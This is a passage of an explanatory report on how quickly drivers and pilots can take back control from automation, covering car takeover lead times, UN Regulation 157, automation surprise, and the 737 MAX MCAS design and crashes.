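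Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 papers and found that drivers given longer lead times generally respond later, drive more steadily and crash less often. They also cite a 2022 meta-analysis of takeover performance by Weaver and DeLucia to support the finding that lead time affects both the speed and quality of takeovers. Longer lead times do not always bring later responses, however. In one experiment in the review, by Wu and colleagues (2024), average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second lead time to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second lead time, then fell to 3.08 seconds with a 15-second lead time. Two other experiments found almost no change in takeover time between lead times of roughly 4 and 7 seconds.

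Extra lead time also seems to stop helping at some point. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the lead time grows beyond what the driver needs, then get worse when the request comes so early that it feels like a false alarm. The evidence for the improvement is much stronger than the evidence for the decline. Older people in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15, so the turning point, if there is one, must depend heavily on the driver and the task.

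Recommended lead times in the reviewed experiments range from 5 to 15 seconds. However, in eight of the eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues list, the researchers recommended the longest lead time they had tried, or a longer one. A team that compares 4 seconds with 7 and recommends 7 has shown that 4 is too short, but drivers may need more than 7.

Liang and colleagues had also run their own experiment, reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). Fifty-seven drivers each made nine takeovers at 100 km/h with a lead time of 7 seconds. They focused on the takeover buffer, the time left after the driver's first deliberate action. Drivers with a buffer of 5 or 6 seconds were the most satisfied and braked and steered most gently. Heavier traffic worsened almost every measure.

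Because every driver had 7 seconds, a buffer of 5 or 6 seconds simply means that the driver acted within 1 or 2. Those drivers may have done well because they had plenty of time left, or because they were the quickest and most alert people in the easiest traffic. The experiment cannot tell these apart. Asked how much time they would have liked, drivers generally wanted more than 7 seconds, and slower ones wanted more than faster ones. The fitted line was

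$$\text{preferred lead time} = 0.86 \times \text{takeover time} + 6.14$$

in seconds, or about 8.3 seconds for someone who acts after 2.5. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds. None of their participants tried such a system, and it would depend on how well sensors can predict readiness.

### The first action is not recovery

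A startled driver can stamp on the brake within a second without knowing what is ahead. In studies covered by the 2026 review, drivers took about the same time to put their hands back on the wheel in very different situations, probably because the movement is mostly reflex. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which reaction time and whether drivers had their eyes on the road only weakly predicted how well they controlled the car. Drivers who respond quickly can still brake hard and leave a small margin from the obstacle, as Gold and colleagues' 5-second group did.

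Recovery also continues long after the driver's first action. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) describes a study of 37 experienced drivers in the University of Leeds simulator. The automation drove at 70 mph on a motorway. In one drive it switched itself off every six minutes, and in another it did so whenever the driver had looked away from the road ahead for 10 seconds. Each time, the driver had to steer and control the speed for a minute before automation resumed.

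For about 10 seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. Corrections then rose sharply, along with the car's side-to-side movement, and both settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. A takeover experiment that measured only the time to the driver's first action would have missed nearly all of this. Drivers would be badly prepared for a second problem during this period, but the 40 seconds is not a minimum safe lead time, because no emergency was involved and a car that moves about within its lane is not necessarily in danger.

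Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers regain control better when they expect the handover. Gaze was steadier after the predictable six-minute switch-offs, but the difference in lane-keeping between the two drives was not statistically significant. The unpredictable switch-offs happened only when drivers were looking away, so some of the difference between the drives may come from inattention rather than surprise.

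The duration of the whole manoeuvre is also hard to interpret. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared takeovers for an unexpected pedestrian, which took about 15 seconds, with takeovers for a crash ahead, which took about 8.6. Holding a conversation or doing a memory task beforehand made no significant difference. The longer time does not show that drivers coped worse with the pedestrian, since a moving person may require a longer manoeuvre than a stationary wreck. The null result is also weak evidence that the secondary tasks are harmless, because participants rated the drives with the memory task as less mentally demanding than the drives with no task, which suggests that the task did not load them as intended.

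Researchers have not agreed on a better measure. In their review, Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of how a takeover turned out, including the shortest time to collision, the hardest braking, steering variability and the driver's sense of risk. Two experiments on the same warning can lead to opposite conclusions if one judges success by gentle braking and the other by distance from the obstacle.

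### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis used a real car. The 2026 review gives figures for 1,143 takeovers on the road by four manufacturers' test drivers. The overall mean was 1.14 seconds, and the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These times differ from those measured in simulators, but probably more because test drivers are paid to watch the automation than because they were in real cars.

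*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared simulator and road driving more directly. Twenty-six people drove in a simulator and twelve drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged on two English motorways, all without time pressure. The median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road, and the longest times were 25.75 and 15.41 seconds. The simulator drivers appear to be the same 26 people whom Eriksson and Stanton studied, since their number, ages and range of times all match. The two papers should therefore not count as separate evidence for very slow responses.

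The drivers on the road had several advantages. They could take over with the brake, the wheel or a stalk beside it, while those in the simulator had to find a button on a touchscreen. They had extra driver training and were using a Level 2 system that required them to stay attentive. Real danger may also have made them quicker. In both settings a request came every 30 to 45 seconds, far more often than any owner would experience.

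Eriksson and colleagues concluded that simulators have relative validity, meaning that they show the right direction of an effect even if the exact times are wrong. Their main evidence was a correlation of 0.97 between simulator and road times, but they had first sorted both sets from fastest to slowest, which makes almost any two sets of times correlate strongly. The result shows that both distributions have a similar shape, including a long tail of slow responses, but not that a phone or a quieter warning would slow drivers on the road as much as in the laboratory.

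Zhang and colleagues found that simulator quality had no significant effect on takeover time, but *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reports shorter times in the best simulators. It also reports that urgency slowed drivers down in those simulators, a result the researchers thought unreasonable.

Simulator studies could overestimate or underestimate takeover times. Participants cannot be hurt, which may make them slower, but they know that a takeover is coming, which makes them faster. Nobody has yet reproduced the most relevant case, a driver who has used the system without trouble for a year and is now absorbed in an email. Laboratory comparisons, such as between an audible alert and a silent icon, are more reliable than any absolute takeover time.

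### Planning for the slowest drivers

Most takeover times cluster at the fast end, with a tail of slower ones. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. Eriksson and colleagues treated their response times as lognormal, and Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution fit the study averages better than a bell curve.

As an illustration, suppose that individual takeover times are lognormal with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.5. These values are invented, but they give a mean of 2.8 seconds, close to the 2.72 in the meta-analysis. The time within which 99% of drivers have acted is

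$$2.5 \times e^{0.5 \times 2.326} \approx 8.0 \text{ seconds}$$

and the share of drivers who take longer than 10 seconds is

$$P(T > 10) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(10/2.5)}{0.5}\right) = 1 - \Phi(2.77) \approx 0.0028$$

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. That is about 1 driver in 360. At 130 km/h a car travels about 36 metres each second, so the same distribution in metres looks like this:

| Driver | Time to first action | Distance travelled |
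|---|---:|---:|
| Median | 2.5 s | 90 m |
| 95th percentile | 5.7 s | 205 m |
| 99th percentile | 8.0 s | 289 m |
| Slowest 1 in 360 | over 10 s | over 361 m |

Hard braking from that speed takes another 93 metres or so. For the 99th-percentile driver to stop in time, the car would have to recognise the obstacle from about 380 metres away. Gold and colleagues pointed out that sensor range limits how much warning a car can give, and therefore how fast it should drive itself.

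The driver also has to act early enough to complete the manoeuvre. If a lane change takes 3 seconds, a 10-second lead time leaves the driver only 7 seconds to begin, and about 1 driver in 50 would start too late.

A small change in the assumed spread of takeover times greatly changes the estimated share of very slow drivers. With the same median, about 1 driver in 3,800 takes longer than 10 seconds if the log standard deviation is 0.4, and 1 in 96 does if it is 0.6. Experiments are too small to distinguish these cases directly. A study would need about 1,080 participants to have a 95% chance of including at least one driver from the slowest 1 in 360, and the studies in the meta-analysis averaged about 35.

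The curve also leaves out drivers who never respond. If 1 driver in 200 is asleep or ill and never responds, the share who have not acted after 10 seconds rises from 1 in 360 to about 1 in 130, and a longer lead time will not help most of them.

### Asking in stages

If the car can predict well in advance that it will need the driver, it can first signal the driver to get ready and later signal the driver to take over. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) attribute the advantage of this approach to the early signal giving people time to look around and the later command staying short and unmistakable. A driver who has already put down the phone and checked the mirrors can respond to the command more like someone who was already driving. The half-second gain that Zhang and colleagues found when drivers could anticipate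 a request is consistent with this explanation, although few studies support it.

The time between the two signals affects how drivers respond. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by J. Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which drivers did well with a 7-second gap and were satisfied with it. With a 9-second gap, they paid more attention to whatever else they had been doing, apparently because they had learned that the first signal did not yet require them to act.

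Staged warnings work for a motorway exit or the end of a mapped area, because these can be located in advance. The car cannot signal early when a sensor fails or a vehicle cuts in. A preparatory signal could also cover uncertain events, such as bad weather that the car may not manage, but many of the signals would not be followed by a request to take over, and drivers would learn to ignore them.

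### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, the main kind of Level 3 system, in the European Union, Japan and other countries that apply it. It covers roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation allowed speeds up to 60 km/h when it took effect in 2021, and has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023.

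While the system drives, it must keep checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over. Being available is a lower standard than watching the road, so the driver may read but not sleep. The system must have detected at least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. If it has not, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request.

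For a planned event, such as an exit, the demand to take back control must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds. For an unplanned one, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The demand must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration, and it must become more insistent within 4 seconds. The car switches off anything the driver was watching on its own displays. It keeps driving during the demand and may slow down.

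If the driver has still not taken over, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the demand started, but it may begin at once if there is a severe fault. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s².

A car that travels for 10 seconds at 130 km/h and then brakes at 4 m/s² covers about 525 metres before it stops. From 60 km/h, it covers about 200 metres. The rules don't require the car to detect an obstacle that far ahead, because the system must keep avoiding collisions during the 10 seconds, with an emergency manoeuvre if necessary. In the standard experiment, a driver who does nothing crashes, whereas under the regulation the slowest drivers should end up in a car that is coming to a halt.

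That outcome is also risky, because a car stopped in a motorway lane endangers everyone behind it. It could also happen more often than the illustrative 1 in 360. A driver who sees no obstacle ahead has little reason to rush, and some of Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried participants took far longer than 10 seconds. The more insistent warning after 4 seconds should hurry many drivers, but experiments would need to imitate the regulation's sequence to measure by how much.

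The regulation partly addresses hasty first actions. If a driver responds to the demand only by gripping the wheel, the car must confirm that the driver is attentive, for example by checking where they are looking, before it hands over control. The regulation does not require the car to wait until steering has settled, which took 35 to 40 seconds in the study by Merat and colleagues. A driver who grips the wheel and looks ahead after 3 seconds can therefore be in sole control well before then.

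### Level 3 in late 2026

The Level 3 cars sold to customers were limited to conditions where a slow takeover is less dangerous. Mercedes-Benz gave drivers 10 seconds to resume control, as Liang and colleagues note. In Germany its system first worked at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95, while BMW's worked only up to 60. In December 2025 China's industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for designated roads, one from Changan at up to 50 km/h and one from Arcfox at up to 80. A slower car travels less far while the driver takes over, but a low maximum speed means the driver may look away mainly in traffic jams, which limits what buyers will pay for the system.

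Both German carmakers have since pulled back from Level 3, while Ford and General Motors each plan an eyes-off system for 2028. Such systems would be more useful at higher speeds, but a late takeover would also be more dangerous unless the car can keep driving safely until somebody responds. A car that can do this reliably and then stop somewhere safe has most of what Level 4 requires. UN Regulation 157 does not apply in the United States, so Ford and General Motors will have to decide for themselves how long their cars there should give the driver to take over.

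## How long does a pilot need to understand a failure?

A driver who takes over from a car can usually see the problem through the windscreen, but a pilot often can't, because the fault may be in a sensor or a computer. In one simulator experiment, pilots responded to clearly announced faults in about 5 seconds, but airline pilots took an average of 43 seconds to respond to an airspeed failure that came with no warning. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would deal with a particular flight control failure within 4 seconds. Two crashes that began with that failure killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

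### Automation surprise

An automation surprise happens when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied these surprises in the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along a route the pilots have programmed. They asked pilots to describe times when the system had surprised them, then had 20 pilots fly a simulated trip with tasks chosen to expose gaps in their understanding. Most of the difficulties came from losing track of which mode the system was in or not knowing how its modes affected one another.

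Mode changes are easy to follow when they happen as a pilot presses a button. Pilots were more likely to miss changes that the system makes by itself minutes later, when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude or nears a speed limit. The main sign of such a change is a few new letters on the flight mode annunciator, with no explanation of why the mode changed or what will happen next. A pilot who wasn't looking may find out only when the aircraft levels off or speeds up.

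Robert de Boer and Sidney Dekker compared two explanations of these surprises in a 2017 survey of airline pilots. The first is that the individual pilot lapsed by trusting the automation too much and failing to check it. The second is that the pilot had a reasonable understanding of the situation, based on the displays and the rest of the crew, until something contradicted it. The pilots' answers fitted the second explanation better, although people recalling their own surprises may prefer an account that does not blame them. If lapses are the cause, airlines should train pilots to monitor more closely, whereas the second explanation makes designers more responsible for preventing surprises.

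*Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA by Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), describes a simulator experiment by Dehais and colleagues. Air traffic control told 16 pilots to speed up while descending 5,000 feet. Doing both would have made the aircraft too fast, so the automation levelled off instead. Seven pilots worked out what was happening and reduced speed, after 18 seconds on average. That average excludes the other nine, who did not. When the researchers added a cue that pointed out the conflict, all the pilots responded correctly, and sooner. The pilots were at an aerospace school and had an average of 200 hours' experience of automated functions, so an airline crew might do better without the cue.

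The pilots of Air France flight 447 faced a sudden handover with unclear cues. In June 2009, at night over the Atlantic, ice blocked the pitot probes that measure the aircraft's airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand without a reliable speed reading. The pilot at the controls raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

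The French investigators concluded that the failure messages, which appeared one after another, did not help the crew diagnose the blocked probes quickly or connect the messages with the right procedure. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares this with the 737 MAX crashes, in which the pilots also faced several alerts and no clear statement of the cause.

### Startle and surprise

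Startle and surprise often occur together, but they affect pilots differently. Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and the pilot may need a moment to calm down. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what is happening, and it can develop slowly and quietly. A surprised pilot has to replace their old understanding of the situation with a new one before a trained procedure comes to mind.

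Landman, Groen and colleagues measured the effect of surprise by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. The pilots first reviewed the FAA's recovery procedure and practised it in the simulator. The experimenters then told them when one of the two test stalls would come. Before the other, they led the pilots to believe that the stall exercises were over and that the next part of the session would cover illusions of motion. They asked each pilot to rate motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, and started the stall while the pilot was looking at the scale. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

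| Result for 20 pilots | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time to first control input | 2.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Lowered the nose promptly and for long enough | 10 | 5 |
| Used trim to help hold the nose down | 9 | 3 |
| Average height lost | 1,508 ft | 1,693 ft |

Some of the two-second delay comes from looking away, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of surprise. Looking away is a harder way to explain why the pilots also acted differently. Lowering the nose is the essential step in recovering from a stall, and the number of pilots who did it first fell from 16 to 6 when they were surprised, although all of them had practised it that day. No pilot met more of the four criteria when surprised than when not surprised. All of them still recovered, losing only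 moderately more height.

The pilots rated the unexpected stall much more surprising and somewhat more startling, but not significantly more frightening, and their heart rates rose by about the same amount both times. This suggests that surprise can disrupt a procedure without much fear. A real emergency would probably add fear. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article on a simulator study of 40 two-pilot crews, a strong startle may impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, but that figure is an upper limit from earlier research.

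### The pilot in Boeing's safety analysis

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose further up when it is already high. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

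Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle 5 seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. To stop this permanently, they had to use two cutout switches between the seats.

Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS acted when it shouldn't. It assumed pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column and, if the movement continued, carry out the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing therefore rated the failure "major", meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The more serious ratings are "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

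A failure's rating determines how reliable the system must be. By convention, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. If a failure occurred as often as the major limit allows, pilots would have to control it in all but about 1 in 10,000 cases to stay within the catastrophic limit. By rating the failure as major, Boeing was in effect relying on pilots to control it almost every time.

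A hazard rating of "major" did not require MCAS to compare two sensors, and the system used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) contrasts this with the MCAS on a US Air Force tanker, an existing Boeing design that demanded less of the pilot. The tanker's system used two sensors and moved the stabiliser once per activation, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the control column.

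In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the largest movement it could command from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Pilots tried the failure again in a simulator, and Boeing left the rating unchanged.

For these tests, Boeing moved the simulator's stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the force on the column and see the nose dropping. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. In the real aircraft, a faulty sensor would also set off a stall warning and make the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. Neither the tests nor the safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed included these effects.

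The omission was serious because the same fault caused both the emergency and the distractions. A designer who estimates the chance of a sensor failure and the chance of a slow pilot separately, then multiplies them, will underestimate the chance of both happening together if the sensor failure slows the pilot down.

### What three crews did

MCAS acted on false sensor readings on three flights: the two that crashed and the one immediately before the first crash. On all three, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off during or just after take-off, and the captain's speed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. MCAS began moving the stabiliser after the flaps retracted.

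On the earlier Lion Air flight, the crew countered several movements with the trim switches before noticing that the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down. The captain turned off the cutout switches, then turned them back on, and the problem returned almost at once, so he turned them off again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on to their destination, trimming by hand, with the stick shaker active for the entire flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light.

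On 29 October 2018, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. The crew countered the first two MCAS movements and extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in 6 minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but not fully the last few times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

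Nine days later the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure struck Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS moved the stabiliser for 9 seconds. The captain began to trim against it about 12 seconds after the movement started, 3 seconds after it stopped, but only partly corrected it. After the second movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them.

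By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before the crash. These would have been possible only with the switches back on. The pilots may have been trying to relieve the force on the column. Five seconds after the inputs, MCAS acted again and the nose dropped, and the crash killed all 157 people on board.

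The Lion Air crews responded to the movement quickly and repeatedly, so an experiment that recorded only the time to the first control input could have counted them as successes. It took much longer to recognise that the movement would keep coming back and that the cutout switches would stop it. The Ethiopian crew worked this out, but by then using the switches did not make the aircraft easy to control again. A designer therefore has to know how far a failure will have developed by the time the crew understands it. The Lion Air flight that landed safely shows that recovery was possible, but its crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed either.

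### Boeing's own tests

Boeing had evidence against its assumption years before the crashes. In November 2012 one of its engineers emailed colleagues about simulator tests of a runaway stabiliser during a tightening turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about 4 seconds. Another took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS would respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should treat the failure as catastrophic.

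Two pilots are too few to establish how common a 10-second response is. But the slow one was a test pilot in a simulator exercise, which should have been easier than a scheduled flight with passengers. The result was a good reason to test more pilots or to design for slower ones.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also published internal questions about the sensor. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his trimming, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so on either accident flight. Another email said the problem was probably not a safety issue, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim. Participants in a review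 meeting that month decided against a redesign.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is severely critical of Boeing. Boeing said its engineers and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and expected crews to manage it with familiar techniques. That explanation also depends on how pilots would respond, and Boeing had not tested pilots with the full set of alerts.

### Where the four seconds came from

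*Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), by a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, describes the origin of the 4-second figure. FAA guidance tells test pilots who are trying out a malfunction to allow at least 1 second for recognition and then 1 to 3 seconds for reaction, depending on the phase of flight, before correcting it. Manufacturers seem to have used this test method to predict that ordinary pilots would respond correctly within 4 seconds. Endsley's figure of 3 seconds, in her testimony to Congress, probably refers to the reaction part alone.

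An international panel of aviation authorities reviewed the 737 MAX's certification and found no studies to support these times. The panel noted that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects no malfunction. In FAA studies, pilots of small private aircraft took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a failure. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even for events they expected.

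### What has changed since the crashes

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that a failure could set off, to require the same of other airliner manufacturers, and to notify foreign regulators. It also asked for tested methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for rules requiring manufacturers to use them. Finally, it called for standards for diagnostic tools that show a crew which action matters most, and for airliners to carry such tools.

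The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, prohibits the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about pilot response times. The assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical method, and must take account of scientific consensus. The prohibition takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations following an expert review of its existing assumptions.

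The Act also requires the FAA to write rules that make manufacturers assess each significant change to an existing design using realistic response times, and repeat the assessment if the design changes again. Such a rule would have covered the 2016 expansion of MCAS. Under the Act, manufacturers must also use airline pilots with varying levels of experience in operational evaluations.

The law requires realistic pilot response times but doesn't specify any, and in May 2023 GAMA found that manufacturers still had no guidance on how to validate the assumptions about pilots in their hazard assessments. It recommended that the industry develop validation methods itself. Manufacturers know their systems best, but they benefit from assuming that pilots respond quickly, so regulators would need to check the results.

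In October 2026, the 737 MAX 10 became the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the Act. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it has an improved angle-of-attack system. The approval also requires the improved protections on newly certificated 737s from October 2027 and on existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. The changes include a system for handling false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Such a control could have helped the Lion Air crew who landed safely, because their stick shaker never stopped.

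### Measured response times

Measured times differ most between faults that the aircraft signals and faults that the pilot has to discover. *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events* (Zheng, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight test pilots with eight airline pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator. Each pilot faced three problems, with an instructor acting as the second pilot.

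| Problem | Test pilots | Airline pilots |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wind shear, with a light and a voice warning | 4.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Jammed stabiliser, with a warning on a display | 5.5 s | 4.9 s |
| Blocked pitot probes, with no warning | 23.4 s | 42.6 s |

The response time for the blocked probes ran from the blockage until the pilot levelled the aircraft, so it includes the time taken to notice that the speed could not be right. Only this problem produced a significant difference in response time between the groups. Test pilots may therefore be a fair guide to how quickly airline pilots will respond to a clear warning, but a poor guide when there isn't one. A manufacturer that used test pilots to test this unannounced fault would have underestimated the average airline pilot's response time by almost half.

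The test pilots also had more experience, averaging about 10,700 flying hours compared with 7,300 for the airline pilots, so test-pilot training may not explain the whole gap. All the participants were well rested and knew that the session would include unexpected events, so pilots on a real flight might need more than 43 seconds.

Cardosi and colleagues cite a series of simulator studies from the early 1980s on alerts that need immediate action. Pilots took 2 to 3 seconds to detect the message, 5 to 6 seconds to decide what to do and 1 to 2 seconds to begin doing it, or 8 to 11 seconds in total. Deciding took more than half of that time, even though the alert was clear. The studies used one type of aircraft and are now more than 40 years old. Pilots respond faster to collision-avoidance commands, which tell them exactly what to do.

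Investigators sometimes have to estimate this time without good data. After an Airbus A320 hit a flock of birds and ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, the NTSB used simulations to test whether the plane could have reached an airport. It allowed the crew 35 seconds to recognise the bird strike, judge the loss of thrust and choose a course of action. Cardosi and colleagues note that the NTSB cited no data for this figure, but it is nearly nine times what Boeing had allowed for MCAS.

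Recordings from ordinary flights could avoid the problem that people in a simulator expect trouble. McCollum's *First-Time Measures of Pilot Performance Have Potential to Transform Aviation Safety* describes a project at MITRE, which runs a research centre for the FAA. Researchers there selected about 16,000 records of stalls or of aircraft coming too close together from five years of data on 30 million flights. They measured how long each step of the crew's response took and compared the total with the time available. They then estimated how often crews would fail by running out of time, making a mistake or both.

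Recorder data from stalls and close approaches may become the best evidence on how quickly crews act in real emergencies. However, a recorder shows when a control moved, not when the pilot noticed or understood something. Stalls and close approaches also usually set off a specific warning, so the results may not apply to a fault that the crew has to find unaided.

### Do pilots lose the skills they need?

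Response times also depend on practice, which automation reduces. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

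The association does not establish that wandering thoughts caused the decline, and a single test of 16 people cannot show how their skills had changed over the years. But the pattern fits the 737 MAX and Air France accidents, in which the pilots had to work out which instruments to trust. It suggests that hand-flying in good weather, with every instrument working, does not give pilots the practice they most need. They could get that practice in a simulator, from varied and unannounced instrument failures.

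Zheng and colleagues did find a difference in handling. When the airspeed readings were unreliable, airline pilots strayed from the correct pitch angle by an average of 10.4 degrees, compared with 7.7 for the test pilots. The airline pilots also strayed further in the wind shear, where both groups had responded equally fast. Test pilots train for unusual flying and do it regularly, so the difference may reflect skills that most airline pilots never had rather than skills they have lost.

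### What a designer may assume

The times below have different starting and end points, so they indicate scale and do not allow exact comparison.

| What the pilot faces | Time | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| A stall the pilot expects and has just practised | 2 s | Average of 20 airline pilots |
| The same stall as a surprise | 4 s | Average of the same pilots |
| A fault with a specific warning | 4–6 s | Averages of two groups of eight |
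| An alert that needs immediate action | 8–11 s | Simulator studies, early 1980s |
| Automation that levels off unexpectedly | 18 s | Average of the 7 in 16 who understood |
| A bird strike and loss of thrust | 35 s | Investigators' assumption |
| An airspeed failure with no warning | 43 s | Average of eight airline pilots |

Allowing four seconds is reasonable only for an alert pilot facing one clear problem with a well-practised response, and even then it is closer to an average than a safe limit. For airline crews in normal service, 8 to 11 seconds is a better starting point when a single alert identifies the fault and the crew know the procedure by heart.

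A designer should allow pilots at least a minute to understand a fault that comes with no warning or with several conflicting ones. If the times of the eight airline pilots with blocked probes followed a bell curve, about 1 pilot in 20 would need more than 54 seconds, and these pilots were rested, in a simulator and expecting something to go wrong. Some crews will not find the cause, as happened to nine of the sixteen pilots whose aircraft levelled off. The aircraft therefore has to remain controllable with simple actions, such as holding a steady attitude, while the crew are still confused.

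A manufacturer can test its assumption about how long pilots need by simulating the original fault, such as a failed sensor, along with every alert it would cause. The pilots should come from airlines that will fly the aircraft, and each should face the fault only once, without being told in advance, while busy with normal work. The results should include pilots who chose the wrong procedure or never responded, since an average of the successful times would hide them.

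FAA staff whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed welcomed airline pilots in such evaluations but had reservations about pilots from foreign airlines. The FAA does not control their training, and differences in language and culture make the results harder to interpret. For example, pilots working in a second language can take longer to respond to a malfunction because they have to translate technical terms. But this possible delay is a reason to include them if they will fly the aircraft. Both 737 MAX crashes involved airlines outside the United States.

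The number of crews matters as well. If *n* crews all respond in time, the share of all crews who would fail could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The FAA's evaluations of training requirements usually involve two or three crews in addition to its own pilots. Even if three crews out of three succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 63%. A manufacturer would need to test about 300 crews without a failure to show that fewer than 1 in 100 would fail, and about 30,000 to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 would. A small simulator test can expose a bad assumption, as Boeing's did in 2012, but no practical test could have shown that crews were as dependable as MCAS's rating required.

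## How many alerts can a person use?

On the 737 MAX, one faulty sensor set off several alerts at once, and none of them showed the pilots what to do first. People can usually work through only one unfamiliar problem at a time, so an alert that is useful alone can do harm when others sound at the same time. Operators also learn, over weeks or months, to respond slowly or not at all to a monitor that is often wrong. Designers have to deal with these two problems separately, because a crew can be overloaded even when every alert is true, and a driver can learn to ignore an alert that is often wrong even if it only ever sounds by itself.

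### Several alerts at once

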